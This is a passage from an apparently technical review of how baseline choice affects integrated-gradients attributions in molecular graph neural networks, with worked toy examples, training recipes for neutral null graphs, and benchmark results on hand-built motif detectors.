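| Aromaticity, yes or no | Not aromatic | Aromatic atoms only |
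| Standardized number | The average in the data | Atoms that differ from the average |
| Learned embedding | A point without a fixed meaning | Every atom whose embedding is not zero |

A real atom always has an element, so its one-hot element features can't all be zero. Whether its hydrogen-count features can all be zero depends on the encoding. If there is a slot for "0 H", all zeros means the atom has no hydrogen count, which is also impossible. The small table for ethanol has slots only for one, two and three hydrogens, so all zeros there means the atom has no hydrogens, which is true of many real atoms.

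For charge and aromaticity, zero is a real value that means "neutral" or "not aromatic". Most atoms in drug-like molecules are neutral, so their charge is 0 at both ends of the path and scores zero. The aromaticity flags in cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons joined by single bonds, score zero for the same reason. A network may predict a much higher value for cyclohexane than for benzene because cyclohexane isn't aromatic, but the flags' scores won't show this. In benzene, the flags change from "no" to "yes" along the path and receive a score for that change.

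The baseline atom is neutral and non-aromatic, like many real atoms, but it has no element. On the path to a positively charged nitrogen, the element and charge features rise from zero together, so the path doesn't start at a neutral nitrogen.

Researchers often standardize numeric features such as atomic mass first, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the atoms in a dataset have an average mass of 13 and a standard deviation of 2. Carbon, with mass 12, becomes −0.5, and oxygen, with mass 16, becomes 1.5. If the prediction rises by 0.1 per unit of mass, it rises by 0.2 per standardized unit, so carbon scores −0.1 and oxygen 0.3. Without the subtraction, zero would mean an atom with no mass instead of one with average mass, and the same effect would give scores of 1.2 and 1.6. Oxygen scores 0.4 more than carbon either way, but without the subtraction,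 carbon raises the prediction relative to the baseline instead of lowering it.

*Graph Neural Networks for an Accurate and Interpretable Prediction of the Properties* (2020) predicts how much a material made of many small crystal grains changes shape in a magnetic field, representing each grain as a node. Its baseline sets every grain size to zero and leaves the other features at their actual values. Sizes are standardized within each sample, so zero represents the sample's average grain size, and larger and smaller grains are compared with that average. Because the average differs between samples, zero stands for a different size in each one.

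Learned embeddings are the hardest case because their individual coordinates have no meaning. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes zero the limit of unimportance. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. The argument applies less clearly to atoms, because a language has thousands of words that hardly affect a given task, while a molecular model has only a few common elements, and most of them matter.

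Matuszek and colleagues built a network that detects molecules containing both a fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). They set the embeddings by hand and gave oxygen the zero vector, so zero stands for oxygen in this network. For an oxygen atom, the path therefore starts and ends at the same point, and IG always gives it a score of zero, even though a carbonyl group requires oxygen. A trained network is unlikely to put an element exactly at zero, but it could put one nearby.

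### The skeleton has a prediction of its own

Most layers in a neural network add a learned constant, called a bias, to their weighted sums. With all features at zero, the weighted sums in the first layer are zero but the biases remain, so the layer can give every atom the same nonzero vector. The following layers pass these vectors along the bonds, and the vectors of atoms with different numbers of neighbours begin to differ.

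With a sum readout, the baseline prediction can grow with the number of atoms. If the biases alone contribute 0.1 per atom, the prediction is 1.0 for a skeleton of 10 atoms and 3.0 for one of 30. A mean readout would give 0.1 for both. Skeletons with the same number of atoms can also have different baseline predictions.

Take butane and isobutane again, with all features at zero. Suppose the biases in the first layer give each atom the value 1, and the next layer computes

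ReLU(sum over neighbours − 1.5)

In butane, the two end atoms have one neighbour each and the two middle atoms have two. The end atoms get ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0 and the middle atoms get ReLU(2 − 1.5) = 0.5, so the sum readout gives 1.0. In isobutane, the central atom has three neighbours and gets ReLU(3 − 1.5) = 1.5. The other three have one neighbour each and get 0, so the sum readout gives 1.5. A mean readout (0.25 and 0.375) or a maximum readout (0.5 and 1.5) would also separate the two skeletons.

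Now suppose that the atom features have no effect in this network, and it predicts the property from branching alone. Its predictions for the actual molecules are also 1.0 and 1.5. All slopes with respect to the features are zero, so every atom in both molecules scores zero. The heatmaps are blank, even though the network distinguishes the molecules. Completeness holds, because the scores sum to zero and each prediction equals its baseline prediction.

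IG can only give a score to something that changes between the baseline and the input, and the connections don't change. They do affect the atom scores indirectly, because they help determine the slopes. To see both effects at once, let the "carbon" feature add 0.5 to an atom's value in the first layer. At position α on the path, each atom then has the value 1 + 0.5α. The end atoms of butane still get zero from the next layer, and each middle atom gets

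2 × (1 + 0.5α) − 1.5 = 0.5 + α

At α = 1 this is 1.5, so the prediction for butane is 3.0. Each middle atom contributes a slope of 0.5 to the carbon feature of each of its two neighbours. Every carbon in butane is next to exactly one middle atom, so every carbon scores 0.5. In isobutane, only the central atom is active. Its value at the end of the path is 3 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 3.0, and it contributes a slope of 0.5 to each of the three outer carbons. The central atom has no active neighbours, so it scores zero.

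| | Butane | Isobutane |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the molecule | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Prediction for the baseline | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Atom scores | 0.5 for each of four carbons | 0 for the centre, 0.5 for each of three outer carbons |
| Sum of scores | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The two predictions are equal, but the scores add up to different totals because the more branched skeleton already accounts for more of its prediction. The atom at the branching point has no score.

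The fluorine detector of Matuszek and colleagues has the same property on real molecules. It responds to a fluorine only if a neighbouring atom receives the fluorine's message. The neighbour's own features add nothing to the result, so IG fails to credit it properly, even though the detector needs it. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that masking the connections might help, because the prediction would fall if the bond to the fluorine were absent.

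### Comparing two molecules

Chemists often want to know why a model predicts different values for two related compounds, and it is tempting to compare their heatmaps. Completeness determines how far such a comparison can go. Let A and B be the two molecules, A₀ and B₀ their baselines, and S_A and S_B the sums of their atom and bond scores. Then

F(A) = S_A + F(A₀)

F(B) = S_B + F(B₀)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

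F(A) − F(B) = (S_A − S_B) + (F(A₀) − F(B₀))

The difference between two molecules' predictions equals the difference between their score sums plus the difference between their baseline predictions. For butane and isobutane in the last table, this is 0 = 0.5 − 0.5. In the network that uses only branching, the prediction difference of −0.5 comes entirely from the baselines.

The last term disappears if the two molecules have the same baseline. The graph usually leaves out hydrogens, so toluene and chlorobenzene both have a ring of six atoms with one more attached, and replacing toluene's methyl group with a chlorine doesn't change the baseline. Replacing one of benzene's hydrogens with a fluorine is an equally small change for a chemist, but it adds an atom to the graph and so changes the baseline.

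Suppose that adding a fluorine to a drug candidate raises its predicted solubility by 0.4 and the baseline prediction by 0.3. The sums of the two molecules' scores then differ by only 0.1, so the heatmaps alone show a quarter of the change. The missing 0.3 doesn't belong to any particular atom, so adding it to the fluorine's score would be the user's choice rather than a result of IG.

Ji encountered this problem in a test on matched pairs, which are molecules that share a core and differ in one fragment. Most pairs had different skeletons and therefore different baseline predictions. The difference between the baselines belongs to neither the core nor the fragment, so Ji left it out when measuring how much of the change in the scores fell on each part. That is reasonable for comparing the two parts, but the shares describe only the change in the score sums. The change in the prediction also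 includes the difference between the baselines, so it may be larger, smaller or have the opposite sign.

### Zeroing an atom and deleting it

People often read an atom's score as the effect of removing that atom. This is accurate only if an atom with all features at zero affects the network in the same way as a missing atom. It doesn't in the toy network for ethanol, which predicted 0.5 (with −0.1 for every carbon in the final sum and 0.5 for every oxygen).

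If we set the middle carbon's features to zero, it still collects the vectors of its two neighbours. The final sum contains each neighbour twice, once through its own vector and once through the middle atom's, so the prediction is 2 × (−0.1) + 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. If we delete the middle atom instead, its neighbours are no longer connected and each enters the sum only once, so the prediction is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. Zeroing the atom raises the prediction by 0.3, while deleting it lowers the prediction by 0.1. IG gives this carbon a score of −0.3, which agrees with the effect of zeroing it but has the wrong sign for the effect of deleting it.

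The two operations are equivalent in the main hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues, thanks to two design choices. The first is gating. Each message is a product of three factors, which come from the sender, the receiver and the bond:

message = ReLU(sender × W₁) × ReLU(receiver × W₂) × ReLU(bond × W₃)

If an atom has only zeros, its factor in every message is zero, so it can neither send nor receive anything. The second choice is that no bias is positive. An atom's new vector is ReLU(bias + sum of messages), so an atom without messages gets ReLU(bias), which is zero. It enters the next layer with a zero vector, and the same argument applies there. Both readouts in these networks also ignore atoms with zero vectors, so zeroing a whole molecule has the same effect as deleting it, and the baseline prediction is 0 for every skeleton.

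Ordinary trained GNNs need not meet either condition. The GINEConv layers in Ji's networks add the bond's vector to the neighbour's, so the positive part of the bond's vector still gets through when the neighbour's vector is zero. The receiver's features don't enter the message, so a zeroed atom still receives information and passes it to the next atom. Training usually produces biases of both signs, since nothing in the standard procedure keeps them below zero. Batch normalization, which Ji's networks use in every message-passing block, has a similar effect because it subtracts a stored average and adds a learned constant.

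Some operations also count atoms regardless of their features. A mean readout divides by the number of atoms, including zeroed ones. The graph convolutional networks that Simpson and colleagues studied scale messages by each node's number of neighbours, which includes zeroed neighbours but not deleted ones.

Deleting atoms is not necessarily a better baseline than zeroing their features. McCloskey and colleagues warn that dropping an atom can produce a molecule that breaks the rules of valency, which limit how many bonds each element can form. The prediction may then change because of the damaged structure instead of the missing atom. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020) makes a more general version of this argument. In a sparse graph, removing one edge can split the graph in two, and a network trained only on connected graphs may respond unpredictably. Molecules are sparse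 graphs, and deleting any atom inside a chain would split the chain. Zeroing keeps the molecule in one piece but gives it atoms that belong to no element, so it also produces inputs unlike the training data.

### The case for zero and the case against it

The practical argument for zero is simplicity. It needs no reference compounds or random sampling, so two people who explain the same prediction of the same network get the same scores if they interpolate the same features. Simpson and colleagues describe zero as the common choice in machine learning, and it is also used outside chemistry. *Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for Cancer Gene Prediction* (2023) applies it to graphs whose nodes represent genes. The path raises the node features from zero while the edges stay fixed, and a separate calculation scores the edges with the features fixed.

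The conceptual argument for this baseline is that zero represents absence. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They also want the scores to reflect only the input, not the baseline. A real molecule would not meet this requirement as a baseline because it has elements of its own, so the scores would partly describe what the input lacks.

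McCloskey and colleagues justify the zeros by analogy with the black image used as a baseline for image networks. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a camera can take a black picture in the dark but an atom can't lack an element. An image network also has a single black image for each picture size, so its prediction needs checking only once, whereas a GNN has a different baseline for every skeleton. When the baseline prediction is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the scores sum to roughly the model's prediction for the input, and the user can ignore the baseline. In a GNN, the baseline prediction may be near zero for one molecule but not for another, so it should be reported with every heatmap.

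The objection of Simpson and colleagues that graphs are discrete is unconvincing when only the features change. They argue more convincingly that a GNN computes each atom's vector from features and connections together. Setting the features to zero removes only one of these inputs, so the result does not represent the absence of the molecule.

The most serious objection is that training normally includes no molecules with zero features, so the training data may not determine the baseline prediction at all. For example, suppose two simple networks each give every atom a value according to its element and add up the values. The first counts a carbon as −0.1 and an oxygen as 0.5. The second uses weights that are 0.2 higher for every element, so carbon has 0.1 and oxygen 0.7, but adds a bias of −0.2 to every atom. Since a real atom has exactly one element, the two networks agree on every possible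 molecule. Both predict 0.3 for ethanol.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each carbon | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score of the oxygen | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sum of scores | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Prediction for the baseline | 0 | −0.6 |
| Prediction for ethanol | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The carbons lower the prediction according to the first set of scores and raise it according to the second. No measurement on any compound could show which network is right, because they differ only on inputs that aren't molecules. Implementation invariance doesn't help, since it applies only to networks that agree on every input, including atoms that can't exist. The oxygen scores 0.6 more than a carbon in both networks, so the ranking of the atoms is the same here, but in a nonlinear network the ranking can change too.

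The sign of an atom's score can therefore depend on network behaviour that ordinary training data do not determine. This is one reason to add baseline molecules to the training data, as McCloskey and colleagues did.

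## How can the baseline be made neutral, and what can replace zero?

Ordinary training data may not determine a model's prediction for a zero-feature baseline. One remedy is to add such baselines to the training data, with labels that pull the prediction toward a chosen value, usually a neutral one such as 0.5 in a balanced two-class task. The other is to start the path from a different baseline, such as average features or a real molecule.

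### Training the baseline toward a neutral prediction

McCloskey and colleagues trained networks to recognize molecules that contain a given combination of chemical groups. To get a neutral prediction for the baseline, they found they had to fill two thirds of every training batch with baselines. Each batch of 99 examples held 33 real molecules, 33 baselines labelled 1 and 33 baselines labelled 0.

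The contradictory labels work because the network cannot tell the two groups of baselines apart. Suppose it predicts p for both. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a baseline labelled 1 costs −log p and one labelled 0 costs −log(1 − p). The average loss is

L(p) = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

Its slope is zero where 1/p = 1/(1 − p), so the minimum is at p = 0.5. McCloskey and colleagues report that the baseline prediction reached 0.5. They consider this the ideal neutral point because it is far from the final predictions for both classes, which are close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid is also steepest there, so the path doesn't begin on a flat stretch.

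They used a similar recipe for a dataset of 15,224 molecules labelled by a hypothetical rule for binding to the receptor ADRB2. Of these, 934 (about 6 percent) were positive. Each batch of 100 held 25 positives, 25 negatives and 50 baselines, half labelled positive and half negative. A prediction of 0.5 is neutral for these balanced batches, but not for the dataset, where a molecule picked at random has about a 6 percent chance of being positive.

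Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used far fewer baselines. They added the null graphs of 20 percent of the positive examples and labeled each one 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their datasets have 1,200 molecules for each combination of present and absent groups, with a tenth set aside for testing. Only one combination counts as positive in each task, so the training set has about 1,080 positives and gains about 216 null graphs. The null graphs make up 9 percent of the enlarged training set when the task is to find benzene rings, and 2 percent when it involves three groups.

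Giving each null graph one random label constrains the model less than giving it equal numbers of both labels. The average label over 216 null graphs will be close to 0.5, but a skeleton that occurs only once has a single label, which a large network could memorize. The null graphs also come only from positive molecules. In the benzene task they all contain a six-membered ring, so training does not directly push the baseline output for a molecule without a ring toward 0.5.

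Yamamoto, Cockburn and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the rules of cell coordination in live tissues*, did without random labels. Their graphs represent skin cells in living mice, and the network predicts whether a cell will divide, leave its layer or do neither. A neutral prediction is therefore ⅓ for each outcome. After each ordinary training update, they made a second update on the same graph with all features at zero, using a squared-error loss:

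L = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_f (pₙ,f − ⅓)²

Here pₙ,f is the predicted probability of outcome f for null graph n, and N is the number of null graphs. Every training graph has its own null graph, so this loss acts on each skeleton directly. The resulting predictions were approximately neutral.

### What the extra training costs and changes

The three recipes differ most in computing time. McCloskey and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, so their networks processed 990,000 examples, of which 330,000 were real molecules. Yamamoto and colleagues doubled the number of updates. The null graphs of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues enlarge the training set by at most a tenth.

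Training with null graphs shows little sign of reducing accuracy. McCloskey and colleagues tested two architectures on 16 tasks and measured how well each network ranked positive molecules above negative ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Thirty of the 32 results were 0.99 or higher, and the other two were 0.98 and 0.94. The networks that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues selected for their comparison all scored above 95 percent. Neither group reports results for the same networks trained without null graphs, but Yamamoto and colleagues made that comparison and found no effect on performance. The molecular tasks were easy in one respect, since their labels followed exact rules. It is not yet known whether a network trained on a few hundred noisy measurements would perform equally well.

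The extra loss changes the model being explained, because it changes the weights. Someone given a finished network would have to train it further, and the scores would then describe the retrained version. But its predictions for real molecules need not change. The two additive networks in the last section agreed on every real molecule but predicted 0 and −0.6 for ethanol's baseline. A loss that pulls the prediction for every baseline to 0 would favour the first network, in which carbon lowers the prediction. The sign of carbon's score would then be set by convention, because no measurement supports one network over the other.

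Neutral training also moves the skeleton's effect into the atom scores. The earlier network predicted 1.0 for butane and 1.5 for isobutane from branching alone, and every atom scored zero. If training pulls both baseline predictions to 0, the network can keep its original predictions only by making the effect of branching depend on the atom features. The atom scores then add up to 1.0 for butane and 1.5 for isobutane. When two molecules have the same baseline prediction, their score sums differ by exactly as much as their predictions do. This makes heatmaps easier to compare, but the atoms now receive credit for the connections between them.

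In the cell study, Yamamoto and colleagues found that a network could predict the cells' behaviour better than chance without any cell features, using only the skeleton of contacts and past divisions. A network that outputs ⅓ for every null graph cannot make such predictions when the features are zero. If it still uses the skeleton to make predictions for real graphs, integrated gradients attributes the skeleton's contribution to whatever features are present.

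### Undecided or absent?

Matuszek and colleagues use "neutral" in another sense. They consider the zero baseline justified because all 14 of their hand-built networks confidently predict that no motif is present when the features are zero.

This matters most for molecules that lack the motif. If the prediction is 0, the scores sum to 0 from a baseline at 0 and to −0.5 from a baseline at 0.5. An undecided baseline is more useful when the absence of a group counts as evidence, as in the tasks of McCloskey and colleagues that require a molecule to have no primary amine. With this baseline, however, the total is negative for every molecule that the network classifies as negative, so rescaling the scores to add up to 1 reverses their signs for half of a balanced dataset.

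### What could neutral mean in regression?

A network that predicts a quantity has no neutral output equivalent to a classifier's 0.5. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues include one regression task, but their recipe for null graphs refers only to positive and negative labels and gives no target output for that task.

The meaning of a baseline prediction of zero depends on the units. Suppose a compound's predicted solubility, as a base-10 logarithm, is −2 in moles per litre, which is equivalent to 1 in millimoles per litre. With a baseline prediction of 0 in each case, the scores would sum to −2 or 1, so the compound would look poorly soluble in moles per litre and quite soluble in millimoles per litre.

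The average of the training labels avoids this problem. If the average is −3 in moles per litre, it is 0 in millimoles per litre, and the compound lies 1 above it in both units. One could train null graphs toward this average with a squared-error loss like the one for cells. For a property that grows with the size of the molecule, such as polarizability, the average for molecules with the same number of atoms would make more sense.

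Some properties have a natural zero. For their regression task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues predict logP, the logarithm of a compound's concentration in octanol divided by its concentration in water. The labels come from the Crippen model, which assigns a fixed contribution to each type of atom and sums the contributions over the molecule. If the contributions in a molecule sum to 2.5, attributions can match them only if the baseline prediction is 0. If the baseline prediction were a dataset average of, say, 2.0, the attributions would sum to 0.5. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues compare only the ranking of the atoms, so shifting every score by the same amount would not affect their results.

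*Interpretable attribution assignment for octanol-water partition coefficient* (2023) addresses the same property by combining a modified form of IG with a new GNN, and evaluates the atom scores for accuracy, consistency and stability. These are three of the four criteria that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had applied. They define accuracy as agreement with the known contributions, consistency as similar accuracy across differently configured networks, and stability as similar accuracy after small changes to the molecule.

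Another option is to leave the baseline prediction as it is and report it. Ji does this for networks that predict how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down drugs, and subtracts the baseline prediction when checking completeness. Ji also proposes a network that needs no baseline because it calculates a score for each atom and adds the scores to get the prediction. However, Ji proves that such a network can represent the same function while dividing the prediction among the atoms in any positive proportions, so good predictions don't determine the atom scores. Ji therefore trains the scores to correlate with known chemical quantities, such as the Crippen contributions, which makes the choice of quantity a convention in place of the baseline.

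### Starting from somewhere other than zero

Each alternative to zero changes what the scores are relative to.

| Start of the path | The scores explain the prediction relative to | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Unspecified" category | The same skeleton with unspecified atoms and bonds | Null graphs in training |
| Average features | The same skeleton built from average atoms | Averages from a dataset |
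| Noise around zero | The average prediction for many nearly empty graphs | A noise level |
| Sample of real molecules | The average prediction for the sample | A matching of atoms for each molecule |
| One real molecule | The prediction for that molecule | One matching of atoms |

The null graph of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, with its "unspecified" category, depends on the extra training because no real atom belongs to this category. Without training on null graphs, the network would never learn a weight for it. In an additive network, an atom's score is the weight of its element minus the weight of "unspecified". If the "unspecified" weight kept its random initial value, it would shift every atom's score by that amount.

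### Average features

An average atom can be a better baseline than an all-zero one. If 80 percent of the atoms in a dataset are carbon and 20 percent are oxygen, the average atom has 0.8 in its carbon slot and 0.2 in its oxygen slot. This isn't a real atom either, but its element slots add up to 1, as they do for every real atom.

This removes the ambiguity in the two additive networks. The first has weights of −0.1 for carbon and 0.5 for oxygen. The second has weights of 0.1 and 0.7, with a constant of −0.2 per atom. In the second network, the oxygen slot of ethanol's oxygen atom rises from 0.2 to 1, which contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Its carbon slot falls from 0.8 to 0, which contributes −0.8 × 0.1 = −0.08. The oxygen atom's score is therefore 0.48, the same as in the first network.

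| Atom score in ethanol | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Each carbon, from zero | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Oxygen, from zero | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Each carbon, from the average | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Oxygen, from the average | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The weights in the second network are 0.2 higher for every element. Moving from the average baseline to an atom raises one element slot by as much as it lowers the others combined, so the extra 0.2 cancels out. This partly holds for nonlinear networks too, because an atom's summed score depends only on how the network behaves where the element slots add up to 1. But real atoms have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the training data don't determine how the network behaves at the mixtures in between.

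With an average baseline, an element that is absent from an atom can also receive a score. If 1 percent of the atoms in a dataset are chlorine, the chlorine slot of a carbon atom falls from 0.01 to 0 along the path and can receive a small score. Common elements start close to their final values and tend to receive low scores, so the heatmap emphasizes what is unusual about a molecule.

*Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* applies this idea to whole building units, using averages over the training data. In one copper-containing crystal, the metal units score about −0.07 electronvolts for the band gap (the energy an electron needs to move freely), which means the predicted gap is about 0.07 electronvolts lower than it would be with average metal units in their place. The network also receives separate vectors for the smaller fragments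 inside each organic unit, and these stay fixed while the organic unit's vector changes. The path for an organic unit therefore starts from an average unit vector combined with the actual unit's fragments, which may not correspond to any chemical structure.

### Many baselines at once

Instead of choosing one baseline, the user can calculate the scores from many and average them. If X′ is a baseline drawn at random from a distribution D, the score of feature i becomes

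EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, X′)]

where E stands for the average over all draws. The method known as expected gradients usually draws from the training data. As *FRInGe* (2026) notes, this makes the scores less dependent on any single baseline and more stable in practice.

Completeness carries over in a modified form. For each baseline, the scores sum to F(x) − F(X′). Taking the average of both sides gives

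Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(X′)]

The averaged scores add up to the prediction for the molecule minus the average prediction for the baselines. If a model predicts 0.8 for a molecule and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for three baselines, the scores for each baseline sum to 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1. The average of these sums is 0.3, which equals 0.8 − 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues show that linearity and implementation invariance also still hold, but sensitivity must be restated in terms of the average baseline prediction.

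Averaging over many baselines gives a neutral reference without retraining. In a balanced two-class dataset, the average prediction of a well-fitted network is close to 0.5, and in regression it is close to the average label. However, the individual baselines are not neutral, and the average can hide large differences between them. Averaging also takes more computation, because 50 baselines with 100 steps each require 5,000 gradients per molecule.

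*FRInGe* defines the reference point in the space of the model's predictive distributions, so the user doesn't have to pick a reference input by hand. This resembles training a baseline to give an output of 0.5, since both start from the desired output.

Drawing baselines from the training data is easy with images of equal size, because every pixel has a counterpart. Molecules have different numbers of atoms, and the atoms have no natural order that could be used to match them between molecules. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (Mahindran, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with Gradient SHAP, which averages IG over several baselines made by adding small random noise to a vector of zeros.

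Noise of this kind keeps the skeleton and needs no matching, but it doesn't make the baseline more chemically realistic, because the average starting point is still zero. In a linear network, the averaged scores are exactly those of the zero baseline, since the positive and negative deviations cancel. In a nonlinear network, the noise smooths out irregularities near the start of the path, which helps if the slopes at exactly zero are atypical.

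A third possibility is to keep the skeleton and give each atom the features of a random atom from the dataset. Every baseline atom would then have an element, though many of the resulting molecules would break valency rules.

### A real molecule as the reference

Chemists usually compare compounds with other compounds, so a real molecule is the most natural reference. If molecule A is explained relative to molecule R, the scores sum to F(A) − F(R), a predicted difference that chemists can test by measuring both compounds.

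Propane can serve as the reference for ethanol. Both have three heavy atoms in a row, so the connections stay fixed while one end changes from a CH₃ carbon to an OH oxygen. The toy network with one round of message passing predicts 0.5 for ethanol and −0.7 for propane. At the changing atom, the loss of "carbon" contributes 0.2 and the gain of "oxygen" contributes 1.0, so the atom scores 1.2, the entire difference between the two predictions. The other two carbons have the same features in both molecules, so they score zero.

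Atoms that are unchanged from the baseline would score zero in any network. A new group may well act by altering how the model responds to the rest of the molecule, but the group still gets all the credit. When only one atom changes, the scores therefore add no information beyond the two predictions. The method becomes informative when several atoms change at once and the user wants to know how much each change mattered.

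The atom scores depend on how the atoms of the two molecules are matched. If we compare ethanol with itself but match the atoms in reverse, the CH₃ carbon corresponds to the oxygen. The scores correctly sum to zero because the molecules are identical, but the oxygen scores 1.2 and the CH₃ carbon −1.2 solely because of the bad match. A sensible rule would match the largest part that both molecules share, though symmetrical molecules may have several equally good matches.

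Molecules of different sizes are harder, since the extra atoms have no counterpart. Filling the gaps with zero-feature atoms would bring back the zero baseline where the molecules differ. For small changes, giving every hydrogen its own node can help. Replacing one of benzene's hydrogens with fluorine then changes the features of one atom without changing the graph's structure.

The argument for using real chemistry also applies to methods other than IG. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) points out that a graph with masked atoms still contains structural cues that a model can exploit, and calls for masking that keeps molecules chemically valid. WISP, one of the methods that Ji compares with IG, replaces an atom in turn with hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and nine other elements wherever the result is valid, and scores the atom by the average change in the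 prediction. Each replacement gives a valid molecule, but there is no common baseline, so the scores do not add up to a difference between two predictions.

A real reference is simpler to use when comparing groups of products. *Designing lipid nanoparticles using a transformer-based neural network* explains predictions for tiny drug-carrying particles. It uses particles made without a certain type of polymer as the IG baseline and averages the scores over each group of particles. The network isn't a GNN, but the choice shows the advantage of a real reference, because the scores describe how one group of formulations differs from another that a laboratory can make.

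### Few direct comparisons

Few studies directly compare baselines on molecular GNNs, even in 2025 and 2026. Most use only one, and zero remains a common default. *Learning molecular determinants of selective small-molecule partitioning across biomolecular condensates* uses a zero baseline for SHAP, a related method that adds atoms back to an empty graph in random orders and averages the changes in the prediction. Simpson and colleagues do compare several baselines for graphs in their work on another kind of integration path.

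Mahindran and colleagues come closest for drug molecules, because they ran IG from zero and Gradient SHAP from noise on the same networks. They also ran two methods that use no baseline, gradient × input and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients. For each of more than 60,000 pairs of a drug and a protein, they took the half of the drug's atoms that each method rated highest. They divided the number of atoms chosen by all four methods by the number chosen by at least one. This ratio averaged 0.15 in one dataset and 0.16 in the other.

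Four randomly chosen halves of the atoms would give an overlap of about 0.07, because an atom has a 1 in 16 chance of being in all four and a 15 in 16 chance of being in at least one. So the agreement is better than chance but low. Mahindran and colleagues suspect that the networks' imperfect accuracy is the main cause. Because the overlap figures cover all four methods together, we cannot tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from the baseline.

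*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for biological graphs, warns that switching between equally defensible baselines can change which nodes IG marks as important. For molecules, checking this takes little computation: the same network's scores are calculated once with zero features as the baseline and once with average features. If an atom's score changes sign, the heatmap needs a label naming its baseline before anyone draws a chemical conclusion from that atom.

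## What happens on the way from the baseline to the molecule?

Halfway along the straight line from the zero-feature baseline to ethanol, the features that encode the CH₃ carbon's element and hydrogen count have half their final values. The features of the other carbon and the oxygen are also halved, as are those of each single bond if the user interpolates the bond features too.

These fractional atoms have no counterpart in chemistry and do not appear in ordinary training sets. Yet nearly all the gradients that make up the scores come from graphs that contain them. With 100 steps, only the last gradient comes from ethanol itself.

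### What training leaves open

Training on real molecules shapes the network's predictions at the end of the path, and training on null graphs shapes them at the start, but neither determines what the network does in between. This matters even when the predictions at both ends are fixed. One-hot features are always 0 or 1 in a real molecule, and raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so networks that use different powers of a feature can agree at both ends and still differ along the path.

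The model that predicts activity only when two groups are both present could compute either x₁x₂ or x₁²x₂, since both give the same answer for every molecule and for the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides the total attribution for such products among the variables in proportion to their exponents.

| Function | Both groups present | One or none present | Score of group 1 | Score of group 2 |
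|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁²x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | 1 | 0 | 100/101 | 1/101 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use exponents of 100 and 1 as an example and consider the lopsided split equitable. It is equitable for a quantity that varies, such as a price, because a 1 percent change in the first factor has a hundred times the effect of a 1 percent change in the second. But for groups that are either present or absent, the exponent determines the scores without changing any prediction a chemist could check.

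GNNs can easily produce such powers. In the gated networks of Matuszek and colleagues, every message is a product of three factors, and the next layer multiplies the results together. The scores will be reasonable if the trained network behaves smoothly between its training examples, but nothing in the training procedure ensures that it does.

### Fourteen networks with known rules

The effect of fractional atoms is hard to study in a trained network because an unexpected atom score could mean either that the explanation method failed or that the network learned to rely on that atom. *WOMBAT* removes this ambiguity by using the 14 GNNs whose weights Matuszek and colleagues set by hand.

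They took the motifs from a list of 4,860 substructures common in biologically active compounds. Standard message passing can't recognize certain rings, so they considered only the 1,655 motifs without rings and picked 14 of various sizes. The largest network needs seven layers. They then checked each network on molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database, including more than five million per motif that lack the motif. The networks made no errors, even though many of the molecules without the motif were deliberately chosen to share much of its local structure.

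The two readouts both start from one number per atom. Let aᵥ be the product of atom v's final features, after a ReLU has removed any negative values. This number is positive only if the atom passes all the tests for the motif. The readouts are

r₁ = maximum of aᵥ over all atoms

r₂ = ReLU(1 − Πᵥ ReLU(1 − aᵥ))

where Πᵥ stands for the product over all atoms. r₂ is the capped readout on which the plain gradient did badly. A single atom with aᵥ = 1 makes the product zero and r₂ equal to 1.

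For each motif, Matuszek and colleagues ran IG on up to 10,000 molecules that contain it. The ground truth is the set of all atoms in all copies of the motif. They used the attribution AUC to measure how well IG's scores agree with this set. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom, so a value of 1 means a perfect ranking.

With the maximum readout, the AUC averaged 0.971 across the 14 motifs, and IG ranked every molecule perfectly for only one of them. If a molecule contains several copies of the motif, the maximum passes gradients to just one and the others get no credit. With the second readout, the average rose to 0.999:

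| Motif | Perfect rankings, second readout | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 7,621 of 7,660 | 99.5% |
| Pattern 4 | 964 of 1,137 | 84.8% |
| Pattern 5 | 29 of 31 | 93.5% |
| The other eleven | 90,201 of 90,201 | 100% |

This result strongly supports the straight-line path. IG made a ranking error on only 214 of about 99,000 molecules, even though almost every gradient came from fractional atoms. But 173 of those errors involve a single motif, for which IG fails on about one molecule in seven.

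### A methyl group that shouldn't matter

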